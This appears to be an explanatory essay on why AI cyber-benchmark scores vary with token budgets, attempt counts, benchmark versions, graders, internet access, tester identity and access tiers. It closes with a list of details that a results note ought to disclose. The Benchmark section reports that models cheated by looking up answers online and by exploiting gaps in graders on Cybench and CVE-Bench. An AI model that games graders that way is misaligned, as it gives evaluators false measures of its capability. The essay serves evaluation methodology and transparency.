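The token budget can change both a model's score and how fast progress appears to be. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of the same models at different budgets. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. At the frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

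Tasks that take humans longer tend to need more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap, it would double every 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper.

Models on the same chart can have different token budgets. In one AISI chart of The Last Ones, some models had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had runs of only up to 10 million. This matters because AISI found that no model could complete the range with less than 30 million tokens. The lower cap probably had little effect on GPT-4o's result, since Epoch AI observed that it had stopped making progress well before 10 million.

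Models given the same time limit may also use very different amounts of it. Every model in Wang and colleagues' main ExploitGym test had two hours per task, but Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, GPT-5.5 after 70 and Mythos Preview after 102. Opus 4.7's low score partly reflects its tendency to give up, and a longer limit probably wouldn't have raised it much.

### Attempts per task

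Some testers report the average success rate of a single run. Others report the share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts, often written as pass@10 for ten attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The same model could thus appear in one table with a score of 30% and in another with 97%.

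| Success rate in one run | At least one success in 3 | In 10 | In 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 56% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 81% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99% |

The choice of success measure can change how models compare. Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. Both would score 100% on a best-of-ten measure, which requires only one success in ten attempts.

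A reader can't convert a single-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without results for each task. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task in a benchmark on each attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 30% with one attempt per task. If each task gets ten attempts and counts as solved when any of them succeeds, the first model scores about 97% and the second still scores 30%.

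Meta's report argues that the best of ten attempts is more realistic because attackers usually get several chances. That is reasonable for an attack that a hacker can practice offline. But when one failed attempt can alert the victim, the single-run rate is a better guide to the danger.

Testers also need to explain how they combine the attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran each CTF task 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If a model succeeded in only one of the 16 runs, a random selection of 12 would include that success 75% of the time, while the best selection of 12 would always include it. OpenAI's wording seems to describe selecting the best 12, which counts a task as solved if any of the 16 runs succeeded.

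### Benchmark version, grader and internet access

GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on CyberBench fell from 88.14% on version 1 to 76.31% on version 1.1. For version 1.1, Vals AI moved the tasks offline, introduced a stricter grader and kept only the 56 patch tasks that it could grade reliably in the new setup.

Comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark can reverse which model appears better. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% on version 1.1, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the older version. On the same version, GPT-6 Sol is 1.7 points ahead, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

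The 11.8-point drop between versions is larger than chance would usually produce, but Vals AI does not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI's filters could also have changed between the two runs.

A benchmark's tasks can also change without a new version number. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 reported a score of 36.7% for the model on CyScenarioBench. The later system card for Opus 5 covers nine challenges, on which Mythos 5 scored 47.0% and Opus 5 scored 33.7%. Comparing Opus 5's score with the launch figure would show a gap of three points instead of 13.

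What the grader counts as success can affect whether one model's lead looks real. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a gap that chance could easily explain if the attempts were independent (p ≈ 0.38). Under the same assumption, Mythos Preview's lead in exploits of the assigned vulnerability, 157 to 120, is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

Internet access can favor some models over others. In CAISI's Cybench runs, only GPT-5 and o3 gained from finding answers online, which exaggerated the lead of these newer, more capable models. The effect was small. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the review, report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of logs by exploiting gaps in the grader.

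### Who ran the test

In June, OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score equivalent to 233 successes, apparently for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues recorded 157 for Mythos Preview, so a direct comparison would put OpenAI's model well ahead.

OpenAI's figure may be right, since a developer knows how to get the best from its own model, but it would be a mistake to compare it with a competitor's score from someone else's setup. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the academic study, and Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The paper explains that its academic authors designed the benchmark and methods, and it marks the results obtained with Anthropic.

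### Open-weight models against closed ones

Access conditions are especially important when comparing open-weight models with closed ones. On the November CyberBench leaderboard, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 75.24%, above Claude Opus 5.5 with default access (55.36%) and GPT-6 Astra (41.07%). In July, UK AISI and CAISI had found Kimi K3 weaker than leading US models tested with their system-level safeguards off.

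| Test with the closed models' safeguards off | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: vulnerabilities with code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The leaderboard shows what users could get from each model. It does not show that Kimi K3 had overtaken the frontier by November, because these closed models were older than Opus 5.5 and Astra. For a security team without verified access, Kimi K3 may be the most useful of the three.

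Filters explain only part of the difference between the two comparisons. Even with verified access, Opus 5.5 scored 74.58% on CyberBench, about the same as Kimi K3. CyberBench requires only crashes and patches, which many models now produce about equally well. The closed models' advantage appears mainly in tests that require full exploits or long attacks.

For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3. It was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where the targets are real products. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models still have a clear advantage on the hardest tests.

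AISI expresses the difference between open-weight and closed models as a lag in months. It takes an open-weight model's result, finds a closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (behind Claude Opus 4.6) | Almost 7 months (behind Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (behind Claude Opus 4.5) | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

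From these results, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released from January to September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests a lag of more than seven months, so the estimate fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, better than open-weight models in general. AISI considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

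A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 reached by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. By AISI's method, Kimi K3 therefore lags by five months on this range. But closed models improved so much in those months that the best were more than 11 steps ahead of Kimi K3.

AISI gave the models equal token budgets, but at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. A cheap model with a 2% chance of success in each run would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 independent runs. The extra runs would not help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

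### Two evaluation notes compared

OpenAI's August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber and Vals AI's notes on CyberBench both describe how the testers obtained their scores, but they disclose different things.

| Condition | OpenAI, August 2026 | Vals AI, CyberBench 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Names the models, but no checkpoints | Names most models, but lists one result only as "Daybreak Blue" |
| Reasoning setting | Highest publicly available | Not on the leaderboard |
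| Access level | Daybreak Blue or Red for the main comparisons | Labels some results, but does not specify the tier behind "CVP" |
| Refusals and fallback | No counts for the benchmark runs | Refusals count as failures, with counts and the names of fallback models |
| Scaffold | Not named | mini-swe-agent |
| Budget | 300 or 600 turns for ExploitBench, none given for ExploitGym | Average tokens, time and cost, but no cap |
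| Attempts per task | Not stated | Not stated |
| Internet access | "Isolated" environments | Offline |
| Benchmark version | OpenAI's internal versions | Version 1.1, with a summary of the changes |
| Grader | Not described for ExploitGym or ExploitBench | Described for both kinds of task |

OpenAI notes in its footnotes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than GPT-5.6 Sol and uses more tokens. Its better ExploitGym result could therefore come partly from extra computation. OpenAI does not publish the token counts, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference this explains.

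The footnotes also mention strict monitoring during the ExploitGym runs, but not whether the monitor stopped any of them or how OpenAI counted stopped runs. Outsiders can't rerun the tests to find out, because OpenAI used internal versions of both benchmarks.

Vals AI's note is much better for judging the effect of filters. Its main weakness is that its access labels are vague. It also omits the number of attempts per task, although each score corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks, which suggests one attempt per task.

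### The minimum a note should state

A short note can be enough if the tester runs a public benchmark without changes, because the benchmark's documentation then describes the tasks, grader and internet access. The note still has to state:

- the exact model or checkpoint, its reasoning setting and the date of the run
- the access level, the number of refused and fallback tasks, and how they affect the score
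- the scaffold and the limit on tokens, turns or time
- the number of attempts per task and how the tester combined them
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks, and any changes to the tasks, grader or internet access

If the organization that publishes a score did not run the test itself, the note should also name the one that did.

All of this fits in a few lines, as in this hypothetical note: "We ran the 3 November checkpoint of Model X on 10 November, with default access and the highest reasoning setting. Of 116 tasks, 14 were refused and counted as failures, with no fallback. We used mini-swe-agent and allowed one attempt and 10 million tokens per task. The benchmark was CyberBench 1.1, unchanged."
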